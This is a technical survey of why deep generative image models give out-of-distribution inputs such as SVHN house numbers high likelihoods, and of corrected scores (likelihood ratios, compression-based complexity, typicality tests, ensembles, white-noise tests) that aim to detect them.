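| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Pixels | EfficientNet features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
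| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |

The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so the researchers conclude that high dimensionality alone can't explain the failure on pixels. But EfficientNet learned its features from labelled photographs, so the detector has information about objects that a model trained on unlabelled pixels never had.

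Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*. They argue that convolutional networks learn much the same low-level features from any collection of natural images, and that these features dominate the likelihood, so differences in object shape have little effect on it. When they replaced the convolutional layers in Glow with fully connected ones, which have no built-in bias towards neighbouring pixels, detection improved on the difficult pairs of datasets, even though the model's likelihoods were worse.

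Convolutions can't be the whole cause, though. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.02 for detecting SVHN. This model has no layers and represents only the average image and the correlations between pairs of pixels. Its failure supports the part of the argument about pixel correlations, but not the part about co-adaptation, which requires a stack of coupling layers.

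### Errors that barely change the training score

Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density with the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of other images. The proof keeps the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images and moves all the remaining probability to those other images. The resulting density would assign zero to most new photographs, so a test on held-out images would reveal the problem.

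A model can also pass the held-out test and still give outliers the highest likelihoods, as with the plain grey images discussed earlier. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives an example with a million equally likely familiar images and ten thousand unfamiliar ones that never occur. Moving 1% of the probability to the unfamiliar images makes each of them more likely than any familiar one, but raises the average negative log-likelihood on familiar images by only 0.01 nats. With a hundred unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% is enough and raises the average by only 0.0001 nats.

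The example works because there are few unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues think the same may be true of real datasets, since there are far more ways to arrange pixels into a textured picture than into a smooth one. In the extreme case, there are only as many single-colour images as there are colours.

Zhang and colleagues blame estimation error, mainly because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. If so, the true density at every house number is zero, and a perfect model would detect all of them. Any model that assigns them a high likelihood must then be wrong. They acknowledge that this assumption can't be tested. They also trained a PixelCNN++ that lowered the likelihood of chosen outliers while keeping the likelihood of familiar images high, so better solutions exist within the same family of models.

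*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) presents an earlier version of this view. It argues that many different models fit the training data plausibly, so the likelihood from any one of them is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues found almost the same gap after averaging five Glow models, so this can't be the full explanation. If estimation error is the cause, models with the same architecture must mostly make the same error.

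### The most likely point and the typical set

The third explanation accepts that house numbers may have high density under the true distribution of photographs. It relies on the typical set, which information theory defines for N independent draws from a distribution with entropy H(p). A sequence of draws is typical if its average log-density is close to −H(p):

$$\left|H(p) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n)\right| \le \epsilon$$

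For large N, nearly every sequence satisfies this condition. A single vector drawn from a D-dimensional standard Gaussian is a sequence of D independent draws, so the definition applies to it.

For an image with 3,072 values, a sample's typical distance from the centre of the Gaussian, √D, is 55.4. More than 99.9% of samples lie between 53 and 58 from the centre, and fewer than one in 10¹³ lies within 50. But the log-density at the centre is higher than the average over samples by D/2 = 1,536 nats (about 2,216 bits, or 0.72 bits per dimension). An input at the centre would therefore pass Bishop's test with the highest possible score, even though samples almost never fall near the centre.

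Similarly, house numbers might lie in a region where the density of photographs is high but the volume is so small that the region holds almost no probability, which would explain why they are missing from both the training data and the generated images. Wang and colleagues defend a version of this view and regard the failure of the fitted Gaussian as support, because it shows that the pattern isn't peculiar to deep networks. However, a Gaussian is also a poor model of photographs, so its failure is equally compatible with estimation error. Wang and colleagues warn that mathematicians have proved the necessary concentration only for special distributions, which don't include natural images in general.

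Zhang and colleagues object that the explanation requires the two distributions to overlap. If the CIFAR-10 distribution includes house numbers, however rarely, no detector can separate the two datasets perfectly. A wrong model could even detect outliers better than the true one. The best possible score is the ratio p(x)/q(x), where p is the true density and q is the density of outliers, so a model whose density is proportional to this ratio detects them better than p does.

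They demonstrated this by treating a trained Glow model as the true distribution and fitting a second Glow to 40,000 samples from it. The second model fitted the samples less well (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. The result is odd but not contradictory, and it doesn't show that photographs and house numbers are disjoint.

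Their other objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Consider 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 850 billion (3²⁵) times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. The typical set contains sequences with close to 75 heads, so it excludes all heads. But we could remove one ordinary sequence from the set and put all heads in its place. The new set would have the same size and a slightly higher probability, and the removed sequence would now count as the outlier.

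A sequence of all heads looks suspicious mainly because we can think of another process that would produce it, such as tossing a coin with two heads. The particular sequence that Zhang and colleagues remove has no such explanation. The reason to flag all heads therefore comes from a belief about possible outliers, not from the distribution of ordinary tosses.

### The cost of simple images

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a simpler explanation. They rearrange the divergence formula behind maximum likelihood and apply it to images from another distribution q, whose average cost under a model p_θ is

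$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

A detector needs the KL term, because it measures how badly the model fits the new images. But simple images have low entropy, so their expected negative log-likelihood (entropy plus KL) can be lower than that of the training images even if the model fits them much worse.

In published results, SVHN house numbers have an average negative log-likelihood of 2.389 bits per dimension under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and 2.057 under a Glow trained on SVHN. Each figure is the entropy of SVHN plus the KL divergence from SVHN to the model. KL divergence can't be negative, so the entropy is at most 2.057, and the KL divergence for the CIFAR-10 model is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. This is a severe misfit, but CIFAR-10 photographs average 3.464 bits per dimension under the same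 model. The KL divergence would have to be another 1.075 bits per dimension larger for house numbers to be as unlikely as the photographs.

The KL term for the photographs isn't zero either. Since van den Oord and colleagues' best model needed only 3.00 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, Glow wastes at least 0.46. If we treat 3.00 and 2.057 as the true entropies, the gap between the datasets is

$$3.464 - 2.389 = (3.00 - 2.057) + (0.464 - 0.332) = 1.075$$

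On these figures, entropy accounts for 0.943 of the gap and the difference in fit for 0.132. But both scores are only upper limits on the entropies, so the real division could be quite different. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem wanted to compare the two terms experimentally but noted that entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions.

The model probably doesn't generate house numbers because their total probability is tiny. To estimate it from the same numbers, suppose there are about 2^(2.057 × 3,072) equally common house-number images, and the CIFAR-10 model gives each a probability of 2^(−2.389 × 3,072). Their total probability is then about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, or 10⁻³⁰⁷. This is only a rough guide because real scores vary between images.

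A difference in averages doesn't by itself mean that most house numbers score higher than most photographs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability that a random house number scores higher than a random photograph. The probability is at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ is the difference between the average log-likelihoods and σ² is the sum of the two variances. Here μ is about 3,300 bits, so if each dataset had a standard deviation of 1,000 bits, the probability would be at least 82%. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this probability for their own Glow model, and it was about 94%.

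The identity holds for every model, so it doesn't imply that a perfect model would fail. If p_θ matched CIFAR-10 exactly and CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number, the KL term would be infinite and no difference in entropy could offset it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may therefore be part of the problem.

In 2024, Kamkari and colleagues added a geometric account based on intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data can vary around a point. They argue that a model can assign very high density but almost no probability to the area around a low-dimensional surface. For example, if two regions have length 1 in each of these free directions and 0.1 in all others, a region with 100 fewer free directions has a volume 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller. It could hold 10⁻⁵⁰ of the other region's probability and still have a density 10⁵⁰ times higher. Smooth images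 have fewer free directions than textured ones, which gives a concrete sense in which they occupy little volume.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem had already pointed out that their identity doesn't apply directly to models confined to such surfaces. One such model, trained on Fashion-MNIST, assigned lower likelihood to MNIST. They suggest that these models may be less sensitive to entropy, but didn't test this.

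### The same images in other coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem would remain with a perfect model and even in one dimension. They start from a principle of invariance. With unlimited data and model capacity, applying a continuous, invertible function to an object's representation shouldn't change whether a method classifies the object as an outlier. For example, converting a photograph to another format that contains the same information shouldn't make it an outlier.

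Density violates this principle. If z = f(x), the change-of-variables formula gives

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

so the density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f brings them together. Take p(x) = 2x on the interval from 0 to 1. The table shows the density at two points in three coordinate systems.

| Coordinate | Density formula | At x = 0.1 | At x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
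| x | 2x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| z = x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z = x⁴ | 1/(2x²) | 50 | 0.62 |

In the original coordinate, 0.1 is the more suspicious point. After squaring, every point has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish the two points. Raising the original coordinate to the fourth power instead makes 0.9 the more suspicious point. Yet any set of points has the same probability in all three coordinate systems.

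Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. If a density is positive everywhere on a convex space, stretching a single coordinate can give every point any desired density, as long as the desired densities vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, one can even swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier without changing the overall distribution. So even if a flow's latent vectors perfectly match the Gaussian its designers chose, that match doesn't determine which images end up near the Gaussian's centre.

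One could object that nobody raises pixel values to the fourth power in practice, and that ordinary pixel coordinates contain useful prior knowledge, since similar values look similar and small changes usually leave an image's content intact. Le Lan and Dinh agree that people rarely choose coordinates to mislead a detector, but point out that pixel values already result from choices about camera sensors, processing and downsampling, which nobody made with outlier detection in mind.

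Even a routine conversion of pixel values can change log-densities substantially. Image files usually store brightness on a curved scale, and raising the stored values to a power of about 2.2 recovers the intensity of the light. This conversion raises the log-density of an image with all values near 0.1, relative to one with all values near 0.9, by about 3.8 bits per dimension, which is more than three times the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It would probably change that gap much less, because the two datasets have similar average brightness.

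Pixel coordinates also encode a specific kind of prior knowledge. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop interpreted thresholding a density as comparing the data distribution with a uniform one. In pixel coordinates, a uniform distribution produces random noise, which the models in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments easily rejected. The reply is therefore right about noise, but it gives no reason to expect pixel coordinates to help with house numbers, which are nothing like uniform noise.

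Zhang and colleagues answer that a change of coordinates can't give an impossible image a higher density than a possible one, because zero density remains zero. Le Lan and Dinh consider zero density unrealistic, since even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere. But that density can still be extremely small. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one pixel level, and every possible photograph differs from a given house number by a root-mean-square average of at least 20 levels per value. The density at the house number is then lower than at a photograph by a factor of about e²⁰⁰ per dimension, or nearly 290 bits. Such noise wouldn't make house numbers likely in pixel coordinates.

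The argument from coordinates is also weaker for PixelCNN, because it assigns probabilities to discrete images, and recoding every image with an invertible function leaves those probabilities unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh reply that someone still has to choose how finely to divide the values and which images count as distinct. They are right, but PixelCNN shows the same reversal as Glow, so the reversal can't require a density that depends on coordinates.

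### No detector works against every outlier

Le Lan and Dinh disagree with Zhang and colleagues about the cause, but both groups agree that a detector needs an assumption about the outliers. Zhang and colleagues prove that without one, no detector that judges a single input at a time can guarantee better results than chance. The detector may compute any score from an input, even with perfect knowledge of the ordinary distribution P. If different inputs can share the same score, rearranging the probability among them can produce a different distribution Q, from which the outliers could come. The scores have the same distribution under P and Q, so at any threshold the detector flags these outliers as often as it flags ordinary inputs.

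For example, let P be a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and φ its log-density, which depends only on the distance from the centre. A sample from Q is a sample from P moved onto the diagonal line x₁ = x₂, at the same distance from the centre. Plotting a few points from Q would make the line obvious, but their log-densities have the same distribution as those of samples from P, so the AUROC is 0.5. A typicality test fails too, because it uses the same log-density.

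A different score, such as the distance from the diagonal, would detect Q but miss some other distribution. The theorem therefore rules out a universal detector, but a detector could still work well for a stated kind of outlier. The theorem also doesn't explain why Glow's likelihood does far worse than chance at detecting the house numbers in SVHN, because it only guarantees that some outliers reduce a detector to chance.

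### Which explanations can hold together

The estimation-error explanation is that the model's density is wrong, and the feature explanation describes the errors that particular architectures tend to make, so the two are compatible. The entropy identity is true in either case, because it only divides the average score into two parts. Le Lan and Dinh's theorems are also true whatever caused the SVHN result, but they prove only that density can mislead, not that it did so here.

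The remaining dispute is whether the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs has high density at images of house numbers. The typical-set explanation requires that it does, and Zhang and colleagues deny it. Nobody knows the true density, so more measurements on CIFAR-10 can't settle the question. An experiment would need artificial data from a known distribution.

In one such experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, treated its distribution as the true one, and drew 80,000 samples from it. They produced outliers by setting half of the hidden code to zero, which moves it towards the centre of its Gaussian. The autoencoder's likelihood bound confirmed that these outliers tended to have higher density than ordinary samples. A PixelCNN++ trained on the samples also gave the outliers higher likelihood. An energy-based model did too, but its scores for the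 two groups overlapped much more than the autoencoder's.

A correct model can therefore rank outliers above ordinary images if their true density is higher, and a trained model can misestimate the size of the difference. But Wang and colleagues chose outliers whose true density was higher, so their experiment couldn't show whether training can make a model rank outliers above ordinary images when their true density is lower. Zhang and colleagues claim this happens with images of house numbers.

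The missing experiment would train models on textured images from an artificial distribution whose density is known, and is very low on some set of smooth images. If the models still gave the smooth images higher likelihood than the textured ones, estimation error would be the cause. Repeating the training with more samples would show whether the error comes from too little data. Comparing architectures with equal likelihood on held-out images would then test the explanation based on features. If that explanation is right, models that rely on neighbouring pixels should show the largest reversal.

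## Corrected likelihood scores for out-of-distribution inputs

The best possible score, p(x)/q(x), requires the density q of the outliers, which nobody knows in advance. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out that several corrections to the likelihood amount to guessing q. They divide the likelihood by that of a second model, which stands in for q. The second model may be one trained on damaged copies of the training images, an ordinary file compressor, or a network that processes only a few pixels at a time. Other corrections keep a single density model and change how it is trained or how its likelihood is used.

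### A background model trained on damaged data

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed the first of these ratios in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They wanted a classifier of bacterial DNA fragments to reject bacteria that were undiscovered when it was trained. They fitted an autoregressive model to ten known groups, but its likelihood barely separated these groups from newly discovered ones, with an AUROC of 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which does little to identify the bacterium. The share of black pixels is a similar confounder in Fashion-MNIST, where it had a correlation of 0.85 with an image's log-likelihood under a PixelCNN++.

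Ren and colleagues treat an input as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which they assume are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_B)p(x_S). They then train a second model p₀ that should know the background as well as the first model does but know less about the content. In the log-ratio, the two background terms roughly cancel:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} \approx \log p(x_S) - \log p_0(x_S)$$

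A low ratio marks the input as suspicious. To obtain p₀, the researchers train the same architecture on the same data after replacing a randomly chosen fraction μ of each input's values with random ones. With a suitable μ, this destroys shapes but leaves the overall statistics mostly intact. They can also penalize large weights, with strength λ, to keep p₀ from learning too much detail. Scoring an input takes about twice as long as with a single model, because both models have to evaluate it.

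The likelihood ratio corrected the reversed rankings on images. With Fashion-MNIST as the training data, the AUROC for detecting MNIST, averaged over ten runs, rose from 0.089 to 0.994. With CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting SVHN rose from 0.095 to 0.931. The gain on DNA was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755, and the false positive rate was still 47% at a true positive rate of 80%.

These results depend on μ and λ, and choosing them requires some outliers. For the Fashion-MNIST model, Ren and colleagues used NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, and kept MNIST for the final test. In the run they tabulate, the AUROC for detecting NotMNIST ranged from 0.358 to 0.798 over nine combinations of μ and λ. They also tried tuning without real outliers, using clothing images with 2% of their pixels changed. This led them to choose μ = 0.1 and λ = 100, which gave an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST. They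 concluded that the method is easy to tune.

But in the paper's table, the same combination scored only 0.414 on NotMNIST, so a detector that is very good at rejecting digits can be worse than guessing at rejecting letters. Even the best combination, which was chosen using the letters, missed many of them.

*Resultant* (2024) explains why the ratio may not help. Let the gap be the average score of ordinary inputs minus the average score of outliers. Replacing log p with the log-ratio changes this gap by

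$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\log p_0(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\left[\log p_0(x)\right]$$

The gap therefore widens only if the background model assigns a higher likelihood to the outliers than to the ordinary inputs, as it does when the outliers are house numbers and the ordinary inputs are CIFAR-10 images. If the outliers are more complex than the training images, the raw likelihood already tends to rank them correctly, and dividing by p₀ narrows the gap.

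### Subtracting the length of a compressed file

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replaced the background model with existing software. They had scored twelve image collections with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and noticed that simpler images had higher likelihoods. To test this, they averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, then enlarged the results to the original size. The likelihood rose at every step, from pure noise to a single flat colour.

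They measured complexity by L(x), the size of the losslessly compressed image in bits per dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the log-likelihood across all the collections was −0.90 or stronger. Compressed size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 for detecting SVHN, about the same as Glow's 0.083, so Glow's likelihood provided little more information for this purpose than file size.

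Their score subtracts the complexity from the model's cost:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x)$$

A high S suggests that the image is out-of-distribution. A compressor that uses L(x) bits per dimension implicitly assigns a D-dimensional image a probability of 2^(−D·L(x)), so S is again a log-likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a general-purpose model of images. If S is positive, the compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does, which suggests that training did not help the model with this kind of image.

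As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model trained on photographs scores a new photograph of a dog and a picture of a house number, each with 3,072 values.

| Image | Model's cost (bits per dimension) | Compressed size (bits per dimension) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3.4 | 4.3 | −0.9 |
| House number | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

By raw likelihood, the dog is more suspicious than the house number, because the model needs 1.1 more bits per dimension to encode it. But the model uses about 2,800 fewer bits than the compressor for the dog and about 900 more for the house number. S therefore ranks the house number as more suspicious, and a threshold at zero rejects it and accepts the dog.

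A third image, an aerial view of a forest, is also unlike the training photographs and might have a negative log-likelihood of 3.9 and a compressed size of 4.9. Raw likelihood would rank it as the most suspicious of the three, but its S is −1.0, so the corrected score ranks it as even more ordinary than the dog. S is low because the compressor handles fine texture even worse than the model does.

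The next table gives the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10. The compressor is FLIF, a modern lossless image format. TinyImageNet is a set of small, varied photographs.

| Images scored | Glow, raw | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, raw | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
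| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

Serrà and colleagues compared each collection with the CIFAR-10 training images, so a score that responds only to the kind of image should give 0.5 for CIFAR-10's own test images (last row). The corrected Glow score gives 0.618, so it partly detects whether the model saw an image during training. The same effect probably raises the 0.736 for CIFAR-100. PixelCNN++ shows little of this effect, and its corrected score hardly separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

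The formula in *Resultant* implies that the correction could hurt detection of TinyImageNet, because its images compress slightly worse than CIFAR-10's. The correction did make PixelCNN++ worse, but it improved Glow. The formula covers only the average scores, whereas AUROC also depends on how widely the scores spread. Subtracting a quantity that closely follows the likelihood removes much of the variation within each dataset, which can raise AUROC even when the averages move closer together.

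The score has no parameters to tune, but it does require choosing a compressor. For a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROC for detecting SVHN was highest with JPEG2000, at 0.974, and lowest with PNG, at 0.787. Serrà and colleagues suggest using the strongest compressor available, or the shortest of several compressed files, but the SVHN result shows that a stronger compressor doesn't always improve detection.

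In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues found two cases in which a ratio of this kind did worse than guessing. With a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio lowered the AUROC for CelebA images from 0.64 to 0.39. With an autoregressive model trained on TinyImageNet, it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images from 0.28 to 0.39.

### Dividing out the local texture

A compressor relies mostly on similarities between nearby pixels, and a neural network can be limited to the same information. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) built a local PixelCNN that predicts each pixel only from pixels at most three rows above it and three columns to either side. They trained it on the same images as a full PixelCNN and used the ratio of the two models' likelihoods as the score.

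The full model needed 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, and the local model needed 3.25. Both needed 2.13 on SVHN house numbers, and on CelebA faces they needed 3.33 and 3.35 respectively. Using the whole image therefore saved an average of about 400 bits per image on CIFAR-10, about 60 on CelebA and no measurable amount on SVHN. This is good evidence that local features dominate the likelihood and carry over between datasets, while modelling larger structures helps mainly on images like those the model was trained on.

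The ratio requires no damaged images or outside software. The researchers interpret it as proportional to the likelihood under a "non-local" model that captures only larger structures, and they claim better results than earlier detectors that use neither labels nor extra data. They still have to choose the window size. If the window is too small, the local model misses texture that it should cancel. As the window grows, the two models become the same, and the ratio approaches 1 for every image.

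### Typicality and the size of the batch

The researchers who had reported the SVHN reversal proposed a different repair a year later. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, keep the likelihood but reject values that are too high as well as too low. Their test takes a batch of M images and compares its average negative log-likelihood with the average Ĥ over the training set:

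$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right|$$

To set a threshold, they draw 50 random batches of the same size from held-out ordinary images, compute ε̂ for each, and take the 99th percentile of these values. A new batch with a larger ε̂ counts as out-of-distribution.

By the definition of the typical set, Ĥ should be the model's entropy, which one can estimate from generated images. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this, but it usually worked worse than estimating Ĥ from training images. For a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the test flagged all of the 25-image batches from NotMNIST when it used training images and none when it used generated images. The test they recommend therefore checks whether new images have the same average likelihood as the training images, which is a weaker condition than belonging to the model's typical set. It resembles a two-sided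 form of PixelDefend's rank test, applied to averages. A standard t-test on the log-likelihoods gave nearly the same results.

The table gives the percentage of batches that the test flagged. It wrongly flagged between 1% and 5% of ordinary batches.

| Model and training data | Source of the batch | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
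| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |

Outliers are easier to detect in batches because averaging M independent scores divides the standard deviation by √M, while the difference between the average scores of ordinary inputs and outliers stays the same. Suppose outliers score 1.5 standard deviations above the ordinary average, with the same spread, and a two-sided test allows 1% false positives. The test then detects 14% of single images, 32% of pairs and 98% of batches of ten.

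Testing a batch only works if all its images come from the same source, which is a reasonable assumption for a failed camera but not for a website where strangers upload pictures. Unusually high and low likelihoods within a batch can also cancel out. With the group's reported averages for Glow, a batch of eleven house numbers and one image of random noise would average 3.50 bits per dimension, close to the 3.46 of CIFAR-10 test images, so it would look ordinary despite containing no CIFAR-10 images.

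A two-sided test is less reliable for single images. With their Glow model, Serrà and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.845 on SVHN but 0.458 on CelebA, where the ordinary one-sided test had reached 0.621. Their paper also lists AUROCs of 0.140 on MNIST and 0.420 on SVHN for the typicality test, but these numbers match the shares of two-image batches that Nalisnick and colleagues' test flagged. They aren't AUROCs, so they don't show that the test is worse than guessing and can't be compared with the other entries.

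The NotMNIST failure has a different cause. The PixelCNN gave letters and clothing almost the same distribution of likelihoods, so neither larger batches nor another threshold could separate them. The same happened with a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. A kernel test that compares the gradients of the log-likelihood, rather than its values, flagged every ten-image batch of letters under the PixelCNN, but only 27% of the MNIST batches, all of which the typicality test had caught.

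### Ensembles, encoders and known outliers

Choi and colleagues trained five models from different starting points and subtracted the variance of their log-likelihoods from the mean:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

WAIC stands for the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion. A low value suggests that an input is out-of-distribution, on the assumption that models disagree more about images unlike their training data. The researchers showed that for a simple Gaussian the criterion is highest at the centre, as the likelihood is, so they did not expect it to detect images of house numbers. It did detect them, with an AUROC that Serrà and colleagues quote as 1.000.

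Others could not reproduce this. Ren and colleagues measured 0.146 on SVHN with five PixelCNN++ models, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that five Glow models still ranked house numbers above photographs. The criterion may be very sensitive to details of training. In Nalisnick and colleagues' earlier work, the gap between house numbers and photographs was about 2,290 nats per image. The variance term would cancel that gap if the five models agreed perfectly on photographs and their scores for a house number had a standard deviation of 48 nats, or 0.02 bits per dimension. The choice of optimiser or stopping point could easily produce or remove a difference of that size between training runs, although Nalisnick and colleagues changed both without affecting their result.

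Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed likelihood regret for variational autoencoders in 2020. A variational autoencoder uses the same encoder for all images, so the distribution it produces over the hidden code of any one image is rarely the best possible. Likelihood regret is the amount by which the ELBO rises when one holds the decoder fixed and optimises the encoder's distribution for a single image. The rise should be small for a familiar image and larger for an unfamiliar one. A plain background raises the ELBO both before and after the optimisation, so its effect largely cancels in the difference. The method requires a separate optimisation for every image tested.

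A more direct approach is to show the model some outliers during training. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* describes fine-tuning with the loss

$$\max\left\{0,\; C - \log p(x_{\text{in}}) + \log p(x_{\text{out}})\right\}$$

where C is the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the familiar image beats the outlier by at least C, and otherwise it pushes the two likelihoods apart. Hendrycks and colleagues call training on such examples outlier exposure. For density models trained in this way, Serrà and colleagues quote AUROCs of 0.758 on SVHN and 0.685 on CIFAR-100. The first is a large gain over the 0.158 of an ordinary PixelCNN++, but it remains below what the ratios achieve without any outliers. The benefit also depends on how closely the chosen outliers resemble the ones that turn up later. Kirichenko and colleagues' flow, trained to reject SVHN, learned nothing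 useful about faces.

Using a mixture prior changes the model rather than the score. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* notes that when data fall into separate clusters, a flow or autoencoder with a single Gaussian prior has to stretch that Gaussian over all of them, and may assign high density to the space between them. In a two-dimensional example with two clusters, a flow with a single Gaussian prior gave points in the gap an average log-likelihood of −4.87, close to the −3.25 of real data. With a two-component mixture prior, the average for points in the gap fell to −40.11.

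The first image experiment used only trousers and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST and assigned each class to its own component before training. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680 under Glow and from 1,648 to 2,822 under an autoencoder, and both models then assigned digits lower likelihoods than clothing. The clusters can't be the whole explanation, because single-Gaussian models trained on trousers alone or sneakers alone still gave digits much higher likelihoods than the two-component models did. In the other experiment, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, mixture priors had a limited effect on Glow. The method also scales poorly because the full datasets would have needed many clusters, so the researchers trained on small subsets.

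### Scores that use a density model without its likelihood

Wang and colleagues went further and dropped the likelihood altogether. Their test uses an autoregressive model only to predict the average value of each pixel from the earlier ones. It subtracts this prediction from the true value and rescales the result. For familiar images, the leftover errors should be uncorrelated, a property known as white noise. For unfamiliar ones, the model misses some of the structure, and the errors at different positions stay correlated. The score adds up the squared correlations at a range of distances:

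$$Q = D\sum_{l}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

where ρ̂_l is the estimated correlation between errors l positions apart. The researchers keep only the distances that correspond to vertical steps in the image.

With a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 as the predictor, the white-noise test reached an AUROC of 0.83 on SVHN and 0.97 on CelebA, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 for the two-sided likelihood test. Across six dataset pairs and several kinds of predictor, the white-noise test had the best average rank, and its AUROC never fell below 0.5. The PixelCNN++ therefore contained enough information to detect SVHN images as out-of-distribution, even though its likelihood ranked them wrongly.

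The simplest predictor, a linear model that uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, reached 0.95 on SVHN, the same result Serrà and colleagues obtained with Glow and FLIF. Wang and colleagues conclude that the standard pairs of datasets don't test whether a detector can recognize what an image shows, since correlations between pixels are enough to tell the datasets apart. A score near 1 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is therefore weak evidence that a corrected likelihood would detect, for example, an unfamiliar animal photographed in a familiar style. The low scores on CIFAR-100 also support this conclusion.

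Diffusion models offer other quantities besides the likelihood. EigenScore, from October 2025, uses the uncertainty that remains when the model removes noise from an image. If y is an image x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², the ideal denoiser returns the average of all clean images that could have produced y. The covariance of those clean images is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x|y) = \sigma^2 I + \sigma^4\,\nabla^2\log p_\sigma(y)$$

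where p_σ is the density of noisy images. EigenScore takes the largest eigenvalues of this matrix, on the hypothesis that they are larger for unfamiliar images. The formula shows how this differs from a likelihood: the score depends on how sharply the log-density curves around an image and ignores how high it is. Adding a constant to the log-density everywhere in a region, which would change every likelihood there, leaves the score the same.

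### Comparison with detectors that use a classifier

If labels are available, a detector can be built from a classifier. The simplest version rejects an image if the highest class probability is low. ODIN improves on this by rescaling the classifier's outputs and slightly altering the input. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the features. An ensemble averages the predictions of several classifiers. Ren and colleagues compared all of these with their likelihood ratio. The last column gives the results on DNA, for which they had to adapt ODIN.

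| Detector | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | Known / new bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
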